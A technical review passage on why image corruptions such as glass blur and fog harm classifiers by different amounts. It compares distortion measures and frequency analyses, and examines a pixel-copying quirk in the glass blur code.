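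In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) applied the ImageNet-C corruptions to 5,000 photographs from COCO, a set of everyday scenes for testing object detectors. The table lists some of their PSNR figures next to the accuracy drops of the normally trained ResNet-50 in *PRIME*.

| Corruption | PSNR at level 1 (dB) | PSNR at level 5 (dB) | Average ImageNet accuracy drop (points) |
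|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 28.1 | 24.4 | 22.7 |
| Glass blur | 23.5 | 20.8 | 49.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 22.3 | 10.6 | 46.8 |
| Brightness | 21.7 | 9.4 | 8.1 |
| Contrast | 16.9 | 12.9 | 37.1 |
| Fog | 13.9 | 11.8 | 30.7 |
| Frost | 12.4 | 9.8 | 38.0 |

Corruptions that change pixel values more do not reliably lower accuracy more. Fog has 7 to 12 times the squared error of glass blur at the same level, but glass blur lowers accuracy by 19 points more. Brightness at level 5 has about 14 times the squared error of glass blur, yet brightness harms the network least of all the corruptions. Across all 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between average PSNR and accuracy drop is only 0.09.

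PSNR counts every difference in pixel values equally. Adding 0.3 to every pixel of a dark image produces a very low PSNR of 10.5 dB, yet every edge and texture survives. Glass blur swaps neighbouring pixels. In a patch of sky, these are nearly alike, so swapping them changes almost nothing, and the squared error comes mostly from edges and fine texture.

Glass blur's levels are also out of order when measured by PSNR, which is 23.5, 23.7, 20.9, 21.3 and 20.8 dB at levels 1 to 5. The image is slightly closer to the original at levels 2 and 4 than at the level before, and these are the levels where the number of passes falls. Elastic transformation is more irregular, because levels 1 and 2 change the image more than levels 3 to 5.

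### Structural and learned measures

Two other measures try to come closer to what a viewer notices. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images. For windows $x$ and $y$ with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{xy}$,

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2)},$$

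where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The average over all windows is 1 for identical images, and a lower figure means a larger change.

Published SSIM values can conflict. For the strongest Gaussian noise, Becker and colleagues' table implies an SSIM of 0.93, which would make the noisy image nearly identical to the original, while Zhang and colleagues measured 0.17 on the ImageNet-C files. The images differ between the two papers, but not by enough to explain the gap, and 0.17 is much more plausible for such heavy noise.

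Even Zhang and colleagues' SSIM figures do not predict accuracy across corruptions. On ImageNet, level 2 noise, level 5 fog and level 5 motion blur all have an SSIM of 0.46 or 0.47, but one of their classifiers scores 45% on the noise, 28% on the fog and 14% on the motion blur. On CIFAR-10, level 4 fog and level 5 noise both have an SSIM of 0.67, but there accuracy is much higher on the fog (87%) than on the noise (40%).

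Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) measures the distance between a trained neural network's internal features for the two images. Despite the name, a higher figure means the images are less similar. Becker and colleagues found that LPIPS rises from 0.249 to 0.491 over the five levels of glass blur and from 0.206 to 0.404 for fog, so glass blur is the larger change by this measure, the reverse of the PSNR ranking.

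LPIPS also tracks the accuracy drops much better than PSNR does. Over 12 of the corruptions (all but shot noise, snow and brightness), its rank correlation with the drops reported in *PRIME* is 0.75, compared with 0.21 for PSNR. But this is a weak explanation for the drops, because the network inside LPIPS is usually an image classifier too. The result mostly means that corruptions that disturb one classifier's features tend to disturb another's.

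Both correlations are approximate, because COCO photographs are usually larger than ImageNet crops, so a blur of fixed width spans a smaller fraction of the image. Becker and colleagues present all three measures as descriptions of distortion, not predictions of difficulty.

### Stored files and re-created images

The light JPEG compression of the distributed ImageNet-C files makes noisy images closer to the originals. Gaussian noise measures 22.3 to 10.6 dB in Becker and colleagues' images and 24.5 to 13.4 dB in the distributed files that Zhang and colleagues measured. The distributed files therefore have 40% to 50% less squared error, although the two sets use different photographs. The values for fog and motion blur are nearly the same in both sets, so the difference seems specific to noise. JPEG saves space by discarding fine detail, which includes much of the noise.

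Ford and colleagues found that networks nevertheless do worse on the compressed files, even a network trained on noisy images. A plausible reason is that compression turns independent specks into coarser blotches, which were not in that network's training images.

Re-creating the corruptions can change more than the compression. Yin and colleagues used a re-created ImageNet-C from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. According to TensorFlow's release notes, a later version added missing corruptions, corrected the order of cropping and resizing, and fixed the file encoding. Resizing an image after blurring it changes the width of the blur, so such an error may account for part of the unexplained gap between Yin and colleagues' glass blur results and those on the distributed files.

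The choice of images affects the ranking because it affects some corruptions more than others. Yin and colleagues' ResNet-50 and the one in *PRIME* have practically the same clean accuracy, and their accuracy on zoom blur is also close, at 36.6% and 36.2%. But Yin and colleagues' model scores 41.9% on glass blur and 44.9% on Gaussian noise, while the one in *PRIME* scores 26.8% and 29.3%. Zoom blur ranks first for Yin and colleagues largely because their versions of other corruptions were easier.

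### Attempts to equalise difficulty

In an early attempt to adjust for unequal difficulty, Hendrycks and Dietterich divided a classifier's error on each corruption by AlexNet's error on the same corruption. After the division, glass blur replaces impulse noise as ResNet-50's worst corruption, while fog has the second-lowest score, above only brightness. However, the adjustment depends on one old network and changes the scores without changing the images.

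Zhang and colleagues instead set severity by image quality. They designed six new corruptions that imitate camera or transmission faults, and chose the constants for each level before testing any model. They aimed for a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) near 25 dB at level 1, and for a PSNR of 12 to 14 dB and a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.30 to 0.40 at level 5. Not every corruption met these targets, and the researchers warn that corruptions at the same level are still not necessarily equally difficult.

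Two of the new corruptions, one that blanks pixels at random and one that blanks them in a regular grid, have similar PSNR and SSIM. At level 5 on ImageNet, random blanking has a PSNR of 12.8 dB and an SSIM of 0.30, and the grid has 12.2 dB and 0.28. Yet one classifier scores 23% on random blanking and 38% on the grid. On CIFAR-10, where the two are again closely matched, the order reverses, with 41% on random blanking and 23% on the grid. Corruptions that change an image by similar amounts can therefore harm classification by different amounts, and which one does more harm can depend on the dataset.

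A benchmark designer could also adjust the strength of each corruption until a reference network reached the same accuracy on all of them. No corruption would then harm that network more than another, so the useful comparison would be how much distortion each one needs to lower accuracy by the same amount.

In a rough version of this comparison on ImageNet, based on Zhang and colleagues' figures, one classifier's accuracy falls from 70% to between 53% and 57% under level 1 noise (PSNR 24.5 dB), level 1 motion blur (23.7 dB), level 2 JPEG compression (28.0 dB) and level 1 fog (14.4 dB). The fog does similar damage to the noise but has about ten times the squared error. Zhang and colleagues did not test glass blur, but its high PSNR and large accuracy drops elsewhere show the opposite pattern, with small pixel changes doing a lot of damage. Its place near the top of the ranking therefore does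 not come from unusually large changes to pixel values. Fog's place is less certain because it depends on how much fog the designers chose to add.

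## Which spatial frequencies corruptions change and which ones models use

Glass blur changes pixel values little but lowers accuracy a lot, and fog is closer to the reverse. Yin and colleagues proposed that a corruption does most harm when it changes the spatial frequencies a network relies on. Normally trained networks depend heavily on fine detail, which glass blur destroys, while fog mainly changes the gradual variation in brightness across an image. This explanation fits blur well but fog less well, and it does not account for the full ranking of the corruptions.

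### Measuring which frequencies a corruption changes

The method starts with a clean image $X$ and its corrupted version $C(X)$. Subtracting one from the other, pixel by pixel, leaves only the change. The Fourier transform then splits the change into waves of different frequencies, and Yin and colleagues averaged the strength of each wave over the CIFAR-10 test images. To get a single number per corruption, they calculated the share of the change's energy at high frequencies:

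$$\text{High-frequency share} = \frac{\lVert H(C(X) - X)\rVert^2}{\lVert C(X) - X\rVert^2},$$

where $H$ is a high-pass filter and $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared pixel values. They averaged this share over all the images and severity levels.

The filter keeps a 27-by-27 square of the 32-by-32 grid of waves, so "high-frequency" here covers 71% of the waves. Gaussian noise has equal energy at every frequency, so its high-frequency share should be about 0.71. Adding the same amount to every pixel would give a share of zero.

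High spatial frequencies make up a large share of the change caused by noise, and also by many blurs, because blurs weaken or scramble fine detail. They make up a small share of the change caused by fog and contrast. Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) found the same broad division on ImageNet-C at severity level 1 in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, with noise and blur in one group and fog, frost, brightness and contrast in the other.

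The share of a corruption's energy at high frequencies doesn't show how large the change is overall. On larger photographs, fog has roughly ten times the squared error of glass blur. Even if only a tenth of fog's energy were at high frequencies, that would be about as much energy as glass blur's entire change.

A contrast gain of 0.4 reduces the amplitude of every spatial frequency, coarse or fine, by 60%. The change is largest at low frequencies only because photographs have most of their energy there, so calling the contrast corruption "low-frequency" is misleading.

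Energy also doesn't measure a wave's phase, the position of its crests. *Models Out of Line* (2022) reports that images keep their meaning after changes to the strengths of their low-frequency waves but lose it after changes to the phases. Two corruptions with the same energy at the same frequencies can therefore differ greatly in how much of the object they leave recognisable.

### Measuring which frequencies a network uses

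A Fourier heat map shows how much adding a single wave to a network's input raises its error. Yin and colleagues scaled each wave to a fixed strength, added or subtracted it in each colour channel, and recorded the error. They did this for each frequency and plotted the errors on a grid with the lowest frequencies in the middle. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the waves typically changed each pixel by about 0.125 on CIFAR-10 and 0.07 on ImageNet.

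The normally trained networks were sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. On ImageNet, some single waves of this strength reduced accuracy to below 30%, although the objects stayed recognisable.

Heat maps probably exaggerate the importance of high frequencies. Photographs have little energy at high frequencies, so adding a wave of fixed strength makes a much larger relative change there than at low frequencies. The wave is also an unfamiliar pattern, and it may cause errors even if the network doesn't normally use that frequency to recognise objects.

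Training on heavily filtered images tests more directly whether a frequency range contains useful information. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on images with most frequencies removed. Accuracy stayed above 30% with only low frequencies, which made the images look like blobs of colour. It reached 50% with only high frequencies, which left the images almost invisible until the researchers amplified them. Guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. Both ends of the frequency range therefore help identify objects, and training on ordinary photographs does not push a network to ignore either.

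Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measured sensitivity without adding waves. They calculated the gradient of a network's loss, which shows how much a tiny change to each pixel would raise the loss, and took its Fourier transform. If $P(u,v)$ is the squared strength of the gradient at position $(u,v)$ on the frequency grid, the sensitivity to frequency band $k$ is

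$$P_k = \frac{\sum_{r(u,v)=k} P(u,v)}{\sum_{r(u,v)\geq 1} P(u,v)},$$

where $r(u,v)$ is the distance from the centre of the grid, rounded to a whole number. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks were most sensitive to high frequencies. ImageNet networks responded to a wide range, with a peak in the middle, and networks trained on photographs of house numbers responded mostly to low frequencies. Sensitivity therefore depends on the training images, and also on the network's design.

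Krishnamachari and colleagues then removed high frequencies from the test images of networks trained only on unfiltered images. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 24.9% when the filter kept about 15% of the waves. On a 25-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy fell only from 84.6% to 77.2% when the filter kept about 9%.

Image size explains much of that difference. The filtered ImageNet pictures kept patterns that repeat up to 37 times across the image. A CIFAR image can show at most 16 repeats, and the filter kept only patterns with up to seven. "High frequency" on CIFAR-10 therefore includes detail that would count as fairly coarse on ImageNet, which helps explain why slight glass blur is so damaging on small images.

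### Putting a filter in front of the network

Yin and colleagues' filter experiment shows the difference between glass blur and fog most clearly. They trained networks with either a low-pass or a high-pass filter applied to the input images. The low-pass filter kept 22% of the waves on CIFAR-10 and only 4% on ImageNet. The high-pass filter removed only 6% of the waves on CIFAR-10 and less than 1% on ImageNet, though these included the image's average brightness. The table gives percentage accuracy for the corruptions they tested on both datasets.

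| Corruption | CIFAR-10, no filter | CIFAR-10, low-pass | CIFAR-10, high-pass | ImageNet, no filter | ImageNet, low-pass | ImageNet, high-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 96.3 | 92.4 | 93.8 | 76.2 | 70.8 | 75.0 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 87.7 | 47.4 | 41.9 | 60.0 | 34.6 |
| Defocus blur | 84.6 | 90.6 | 74.9 | 50.2 | 58.0 | 44.1 |
| Zoom blur | 80.5 | 89.9 | 65.1 | 36.6 | 41.8 | 28.3 |
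| Pixelation | 73.2 | 91.6 | 62.3 | 58.3 | 67.9 | 52.4 |
| Elastic | 86.0 | 88.4 | 78.7 | 56.4 | 62.1 | 52.6 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 74.5 | 53.7 | 42.9 | 48.9 | 38.4 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 60.0 | 36.2 | 42.1 | 47.4 | 37.4 |
| JPEG | 80.1 | 84.1 | 64.0 | 66.3 | 56.9 | 63.9 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 90.0 | 92.8 | 69.8 | 62.1 | 69.2 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 69.2 | 78.1 | 44.5 | 34.7 | 49.1 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 81.9 | 88.1 | 57.2 | 40.3 | 64.6 |

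On ImageNet, fog does more damage than glass blur with the low-pass filter, lowering accuracy by 31 percentage points compared with 11 for glass blur. The order reverses with the high-pass filter, where glass blur lowers accuracy by 40 points and fog by 10.

On CIFAR-10, the low-pass filter reduces the accuracy drop caused by glass blur from 39.5 points to 4.7, but increases the drop caused by fog from 6.3 to 10.4. The high-pass filter increases the glass blur drop to 46.4 points and hardly changes the fog drop.

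These results depend on training the network with the filter. Yin and colleagues' low-pass network scored 92.4% on clean CIFAR-10 images, whereas the ordinary ResNet-50 in Krishnamachari and colleagues' test scored 24.9% with a slightly harsher filter. Adding a low-pass filter to an already trained network would therefore greatly reduce its accuracy. During training, a network can evidently learn to classify images without fine detail, since low frequencies alone support nearly normal accuracy.

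The experiment also has a simpler interpretation. A low-pass filter blurs images, so a network trained behind one learns from blurred pictures. In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2019), a normally trained ResNet-18 keeps 74% of its clean accuracy under glass blur on a five-class version of ImageNet. A ResNet-18 trained on defocus blur keeps 98%, as much as one trained on glass blur itself. The filter result may therefore owe as much to familiarity with blurred images as to a preference for low frequencies. Both interpretations imply that glass blur leaves enough coarse structure to identify most objects.

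The high-pass result is harder to interpret because the ImageNet filter removes only the overall brightness and some of the broadest patterns, which are among the things fog changes most. A network trained on the filtered images therefore doesn't have to work from fine detail alone.

### Noise training and adversarial training

The same trade-off between blur and fog had appeared in earlier work by Ford and colleagues, who were studying training methods, not frequencies. One method adds Gaussian noise to the training images. The other, adversarial training, searches for the small change to each training image that most increases the network's loss, and trains on the altered image. Ford and colleagues found that both methods greatly improve accuracy on glass blur and reduce it on fog and contrast. Yin and colleagues' figures, in per cent, are similar:

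| Dataset | Training | Clean | Glass blur | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Normal | 96.3 | 56.8 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 93.7 | 80.5 | 71.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 87.3 | 80.2 | 72.6 |
| ImageNet | Normal | 76.2 | 41.9 | 57.2 |
| ImageNet | Gaussian noise | 74.3 | 52.2 | 47.4 |

The loss of accuracy on fog grows with severity. In Ford and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the strongest fog was 77% after normal training, 44% after adversarial training and 38% after noise training.

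Yin and colleagues used heat maps to explain the trade-off. Both methods made CIFAR-10 networks much less sensitive to high frequencies but more sensitive to the very lowest ones. When they added noise containing only the lowest frequencies, the normally trained network made less than half as many errors as the networks trained with either method. A network that learns to ignore fine detail has to rely more on coarse structure, which fog disturbs.

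Later studies found the same weakness in adversarial training. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (2021), Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that training with much smaller adversarial changes than usual raises a ResNet-18's average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from about 75% to 83%. But every method they compared with standard training lowered accuracy on fog and contrast. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered a ResNet-50's average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39% to 29%, with especially large losses on fog and contrast.

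In Saikia and colleagues' comparison, an extreme case is an adversarially trained ResNet-50 that misclassifies about 97% of images with fog (a corruption error of 118), compared with 54% for the ordinary ResNet-50. On glass blur, its error rate is about 71% (a corruption error of 86), compared with 74% for the ordinary network. Some of the increase on fog comes from a general loss of accuracy, since the adversarially trained network also misclassifies 46% of clean images, compared with 24% for the ordinary one.

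Noise training harms accuracy on fog less consistently. Ford and colleagues found that it lowered Inception v3's accuracy on the strongest ImageNet fog from 51.0% to 39.6%. On the distributed, compressed files, accuracy fell only from 42.9% to 40.3%, and on the mildest fog the noise-trained network did slightly better. Noise training probably helps with the compression damage, which offsets the harm on fog. A ResNet-50 that Rusak and colleagues trained on speckle noise has a corruption error of 66 on fog, the same as the ordinary network, and 83 on glass blur, compared with 89 for the ordinary network. They chose the noise strength carefully and kept half of the training images clean in their Gaussian-noise training, so the trade-off may depend on how researchers apply the noise.

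Training on Gaussian noise does not always help with glass blur either. On Krishnamachari and colleagues' ImageNet subset, it lowered accuracy on glass blur from 68.8% to 55.4%. They used noise of one fixed strength, and Kireev and colleagues found that networks trained only on such noise overfit to that strength. On CIFAR-10, leaving half the training images clean raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 80.5% to 85.0%.

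### Changing a network's frequency preference directly

Training on noisy or adversarial images changes many things about a network besides its sensitivity to frequency. Saikia and colleagues targeted that sensitivity more directly by penalising differences between neighbouring values in the first layer's output, which should make the network less responsive to fine detail. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, adding this penalty to AugMix training reduced average error on corrupted images from 40.9% to 35.9%, but raised error on clean images from 11.8% to 14.8%. As the frequency explanation predicts, error fell on noise and blur but rose on fog, contrast and brightness.

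They then tested the opposite case by training further on images with randomly altered contrast. This improved accuracy on fog, frost and brightness without raising error on clean images. Yin and colleagues had seen fog accuracy fall after training on noise with fog's frequencies, so the frequencies in the training images do not alone determine accuracy. Fog also lowers contrast, so contrast training resembles it much more closely than noise training does, and that resemblance may explain the gain better than frequency does. Contrast training also helped with some kinds of noise, which the frequency explanation would not predict.

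Because the two kinds of network make different errors, Saikia and colleagues averaged their predictions. On the full ImageNet-C, the pair had a corruption error of 55 on glass blur, compared with 63 for two networks with the same general training. On contrast, the errors were 35 and 46. On fog, both pairs scored 53, so even including a network specialized for low-frequency corruptions did not help.

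Krishnamachari and colleagues controlled sensitivity more precisely by adding a penalty to the training loss whenever the gradient had too much energy outside a chosen frequency range. Another version of the penalty encouraged equal sensitivity to all ranges. They tested the networks on the 25-class ImageNet subset at severity level 2. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Penalty strength | Clean | Glass blur | Fog |
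|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | 84.6 | 68.8 | 44.6 |
| Low frequencies | 0.5 | 84.4 | 73.0 | 43.5 |
| Low frequencies | 1 | 83.8 | 77.6 | 46.7 |
| High frequencies | 0.5 | 87.3 | 68.9 | 51.1 |
| High frequencies | 1 | 86.9 | 65.0 | 41.8 |
| All frequencies | 0.5 | 88.5 | 74.3 | 59.7 |
| All frequencies | 1 | 85.5 | 68.6 | 40.5 |
| Adversarial | – | 81.8 | 65.5 | 13.7 |

A preference for low frequencies raises accuracy on glass blur by four to nine points, which fits the explanation. It barely changes accuracy on fog, where the explanation predicts a drop. The best result on fog comes from sensitivity to all frequencies, but doubling the strength of the penalty that encourages this sensitivity lowers accuracy by 19 points. These results are weak evidence about which frequencies help in fog, because they are unstable and cover only 25 classes.

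Mildly encouraging a network to use low frequencies may do very little for its robustness to corruptions. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) describes training a network to respond similarly to an image and its blurred copy. This raised average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images by 0.27 percentage points. Accuracy improved on pixelated images but fell by 1.91 points on noisy ones. Yin and colleagues' low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies so that the network cannot use them, raised average accuracy by nearly six points.

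### Frequency shortcuts

A frequency shortcut is a small set of frequencies that is enough for a network to recognise a class, so the network may learn little else about that class. If a corruption damages those frequencies, accuracy on the class should fall sharply.

According to *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023), networks first learn whichever frequencies best separate the classes, whether low or high, so shortcuts are not always in fine texture. Larger networks and data augmentation did not fully prevent these shortcuts. *Natural Jammers* (2026) describes a test that removes progressively more high frequencies from an image, and reports that some predictions depend entirely on high-frequency patterns.

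Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, searched for shortcuts in networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each class, they looked for the combination of about 5% of the frequencies that gave the lowest loss. The shortcut for the window screen class was especially strong. A ResNet-18 recognised 66% of the original window-screen images but 94% of the images reduced to the selected frequencies, so the other frequencies were making recognition worse.

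Wang and colleagues found that networks were more accurate on ImageNet-C for classes with shortcuts than for those without. The shortcuts mostly corresponded to textures, and many corrupted images preserve enough texture for them to work. The networks did worse on classes with shortcuts when the objects appeared in paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions, which have different textures. The ImageNet-C accuracies are averaged over all the corruptions, so they do not show whether shortcuts are harmful under glass blur in particular.

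Fog can do far more harm to models that rely on low frequencies as a shortcut. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, trained networks to classify tissue samples, fabrics, ground surfaces and other images in which texture matters more than an object's outline. The networks relied mainly on a few low frequencies, which carry features such as background shading, although higher frequencies were more informative. Fog at severity level 1 reduced accuracy by as much as 70%, while mild Gaussian blur had little effect. Removing the lowest frequencies from both training and test images improved accuracy on foggy images by up to 40%.

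This is strong evidence that the harm from fog depends on what a network has learned to use. Şirin and colleagues also found that level 1 fog barely harmed their CIFAR-10 network, which they attribute to its more balanced use of frequencies. It may also be because the standard settings make level 1 fog much weaker for CIFAR images than for larger images.

A network's general preference for low or high frequencies is a poor guide to its robustness. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training. They measured how much of its accuracy each network kept on low-pass and high-pass filtered images, and compared this with its results on several benchmarks, including ImageNet-C. Neither measure predicted performance on all the benchmarks. To their surprise, networks that did well on high frequencies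 tended to generalise better, though the opposite effects on blur and fog could partly cancel out in the averaged results.

### What frequency does not predict

Corruptions that affect similar frequencies can do different amounts of damage. Glass blur and defocus blur both mainly affect fine detail, but on CIFAR-10 glass blur lowers accuracy by more than three times as many points as defocus blur. Brightness and fog both mainly affect low frequencies, but on ImageNet fog does about three times as much damage as brightness. The high-frequency share of a change cannot explain these gaps because it doesn't measure how large the change is or what happens to the shapes and textures in the image.

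On CIFAR-10, impulse noise counts as a high-frequency corruption and harms an ordinary network about as much as glass blur does. But the low-pass filter raises accuracy by only six points on impulse noise, compared with 31 on glass blur. Noise also has energy at low frequencies, which the filter lets through.

The low-pass filter raises accuracy on JPEG-compressed CIFAR-10 images by four points but lowers it on JPEG-compressed ImageNet images by more than nine, almost twice the loss on clean ImageNet images. The gain on CIFAR-10 is expected, because JPEG compression mostly discards fine detail, which the filtered network ignores. Accuracy may fall so much on ImageNet because the compression there is much harsher and also damages the coarse structure that the filtered network needs.

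## What glass blur does to an image and to a network

Glass blur probably does much more damage than defocus blur on CIFAR-10 because defocus blur only removes fine detail, while glass blur also scrambles nearby pixels, which creates false detail. On CIFAR's small images, glass blur does little except scramble pixels.

### The procedure

Hendrycks and Dietterich's program for glass blur has three steps:

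1. Smooth the image with a Gaussian filter.
2. Go through the pixels one at a time, from the bottom right to the top left. For each pixel, choose a random position nearby and exchange the two pixels. Repeat this pass up to three times, depending on the severity level.
3. Smooth the image again with the same filter.

On colour images, the exchange in the second step almost certainly doesn't happen. YAMLE and Seldon's *Source code for alibi_detect.utils.perturbation* both adapt Hendrycks and Dietterich's code, and both use the same line for this step, so the original very probably has it too. The line is meant to give the current pixel its neighbour's colour and the neighbour the current pixel's colour. But the image is stored as an array in NumPy, a Python library. NumPy's *Copies and views* explains that selecting part of an array by its position gives a "view", which shares the array's memory,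 instead of a separate copy.

Suppose the current pixel is red and its neighbour is blue. The program first writes blue into the current pixel. It then writes the current pixel's colour into the neighbour, but that colour is now blue. Both pixels end up blue, so the program has copied one pixel over the other.

The same line does exchange pixels in a greyscale image stored as a two-dimensional array, because selecting one pixel then gives a plain number. *MNIST-C* (2019), a corruption benchmark for handwritten digits, describes its glass blur as local shuffling, which may be accurate for its greyscale images. YAMLE's faster version processes all the pixels at once. NumPy makes copies in that case, so the results differ from those of the original loop.

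On CIFAR, the largest displacement is one pixel. The random offset in each direction is either −1 or 0, because the function that draws it excludes the upper limit. In one pass, each pixel is therefore equally likely to keep its own colour or take that of the pixel to its left, above it, or diagonally above and to the left. The first two rows and columns stay unchanged. The pass moves towards the top left, so it always copies colours that it has not yet altered.

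Copying makes some pixels disappear and others appear two or more times. Away from the borders, four pixels can each copy a given pixel's colour with a probability of one quarter, so the pixel has a $(3/4)^4$, or about 32%, chance of disappearing in a single pass. A real exchange would preserve every pixel, but it could carry a colour several positions in one pass, because the program moves up and left and could move the same colour again at later steps.

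### A worked example

Take a small patch from the middle of a CIFAR image, with black (0) on the left and white (1) on the right. The rows above it have the same pattern. The patch is shown before scrambling, after one pass and after two, with one possible set of random choices and no smoothing:

$$
\begin{pmatrix}
0&0&0&1&1&1\\
0&0&0&1&1&1\\
0&0&0&1&1&1\\
0&0&0&1&1&1
\end{pmatrix}
\rightarrow
\begin{pmatrix}
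0&0&0&1&1&1\\
0&0&0&0&1&1\\
0&0&0&0&1&1\\
0&0&0&1&1&1
\end{pmatrix}
\rightarrow
\begin{pmatrix}
0&0&0&0&1&1\\
0&0&0&1&0&1\\
0&0&0&0&1&1\\
0&0&0&0&0&1
\end{pmatrix}
$$

In the first pass, only the fourth column can change, because every other pixel has the same value as the three it might copy. Each pixel in the fourth column has an even chance of turning black. In the second pass, the changes spread to the fifth column. The second row now ends in 0, 1, 0, 1, a pattern with the highest possible spatial frequency, although the original patch had only one clean edge.

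Over many random runs, the fourth column would be white a quarter of the time after two passes, and the fifth column three quarters of the time. The average row would be 0, 0, 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1, which is an ordinary blurred edge moved slightly to the right. An ordinary blur would give every row this same gradual change, whereas scrambling leaves each pixel fully black or fully white, and the position of the edge varies from row to row.

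The general relation is simple. Let $x$ be a pixel's original value and $V$ the value that it receives in one pass. Let $m$ and $s^2$ be the mean and variance of the four values it might receive. The expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(V-x)^2\right] = (m-x)^2 + s^2.$$

The first term is the error from replacing the pixel with the average of the four, as a blur would. The second is the extra error from choosing one of the four at random. This extra error is large only at edges and in textures.

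The random choices are independent from pixel to pixel, so on average the extra error after one pass has equal energy at every frequency, like Gaussian noise, but it appears only where the image already varies. A blur lowers an image's overall contrast, while one pass of scrambling leaves it about the same because every value it writes comes from the image. The energy that averaging would have removed becomes random variation between neighbouring pixels.

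### Scrambling on CIFAR, scrambling and smoothing on ImageNet

At level 1 on CIFAR, the smoothing width $\sigma$ is 0.05 pixels. A Gaussian filter weights a pixel at distance $r$ by $e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}$, so an adjacent pixel gets $e^{-200}$ times the weight of the central one. This is effectively zero, so level 1 only scrambles the pixels, in one pass. Even at the largest width used on CIFAR, 0.4 pixels, each pixel's original value has 84% of the weight in its smoothed value.

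On ImageNet, the widths run from 0.7 to 1.5 pixels, and a pixel keeps only 32% of its own value at level 1 and 7% at level 5. The final smoothing also weakens the false detail. If the false variation is independent from pixel to pixel, smoothing removes 83% of its energy at level 1 and 96% at level 5 on ImageNet, but none at level 1 and 28% at the largest width on CIFAR. The false detail that remains on ImageNet is coarser, such as wavy outlines and blotches a few pixels wide.

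A displacement of one pixel also matters far more in a small image. One pixel in a 32-pixel CIFAR image is equivalent to seven in a 224-pixel ImageNet crop. A cat's ear that fills a square an eighth of the image's width measures 4 by 4 pixels on CIFAR and 28 by 28 on ImageNet. In one pass with a maximum displacement of one pixel, only pixels in the square's top row and left column can take a colour from outside it. Those are 7 of the 16 pixels on CIFAR (44%), but 55 of 784 on ImageNet (7%).

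Even on ImageNet, glass blur seems to do more than remove detail. Judging by the constants in YAMLE, its smoothing and displacement together spread a pixel's colour with a standard deviation of roughly 1.2 pixels at level 1 and 4.5 at level 5. Defocus blur averages over a disk with a radius of 3 to 10 pixels, a standard deviation of about 1.5 to 5. Defocus blur spreads colours slightly further at every level, but it lowers the accuracy of the ResNet-50 in *PRIME* by 37 points, while glass blur lowers it by 49. This comparison is approximate because the two filters have different shapes.

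### False detail and missing detail

Defocus blur is an averaging filter like Gaussian blur, but it gives nearly equal weight to every pixel within a disk. Neither blur involves randomness. On CIFAR, both are mild at the lowest severity levels. At the first three levels of defocus blur, the disk covers only the central pixel, and the blur comes entirely from a slight smoothing of the disk's edge. At level 5, the filter averages a three-by-three block of pixels.

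Training on Gaussian noise changes accuracy on these blurs differently than on glass blur. The table gives the change, in percentage points, from Yin and colleagues' normally trained networks to those they trained on noisy images.

| Corruption | Change on CIFAR-10 | Change on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | −2.6 | −2.0 |
| Impulse noise | +28.8 | +25.8 |
| Shot noise | +24.6 | +25.3 |
| Speckle noise | +21.3 | – |
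| Glass blur | +23.7 | +10.3 |
| Pixelation | +16.7 | +3.5 |
| Gaussian blur | +6.3 | – |
| Zoom blur | +1.2 | −0.1 |
| Defocus blur | −0.9 | +2.7 |
| Motion blur | −3.6 | – |

On CIFAR-10, glass blur behaves like noise. It gains 24 points, which is within the range for the three noise corruptions, while the other blurs range from losing four points to gaining six. Pixelation, which adds false edges between enlarged blocks, also gains a lot.

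Defocus blur had less room for improvement, since it lowers the normally trained network's accuracy by only 12 points, but noise training recovers none of that loss. It recovers about a quarter of the 24 points lost to Gaussian blur and 60% of the loss from glass blur. Similarly, adversarial training raises accuracy by 23 points on glass blur but lowers it by one point on defocus blur.

These results may arise because noise training teaches a network to tolerate false detail but not to cope with missing real detail. A preference for low frequencies cannot fully explain them. If reduced sensitivity to high frequencies were all that mattered, noise training would also help with defocus blur, as a low-pass filter does.

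On ImageNet, the gain for glass blur is 10 points, between the gains for noise and for the other blurs. This fits the stronger smoothing on ImageNet, although noise of one fixed strength lowered accuracy on glass blur in Krishnamachari and colleagues' test.

### Local texture and shape

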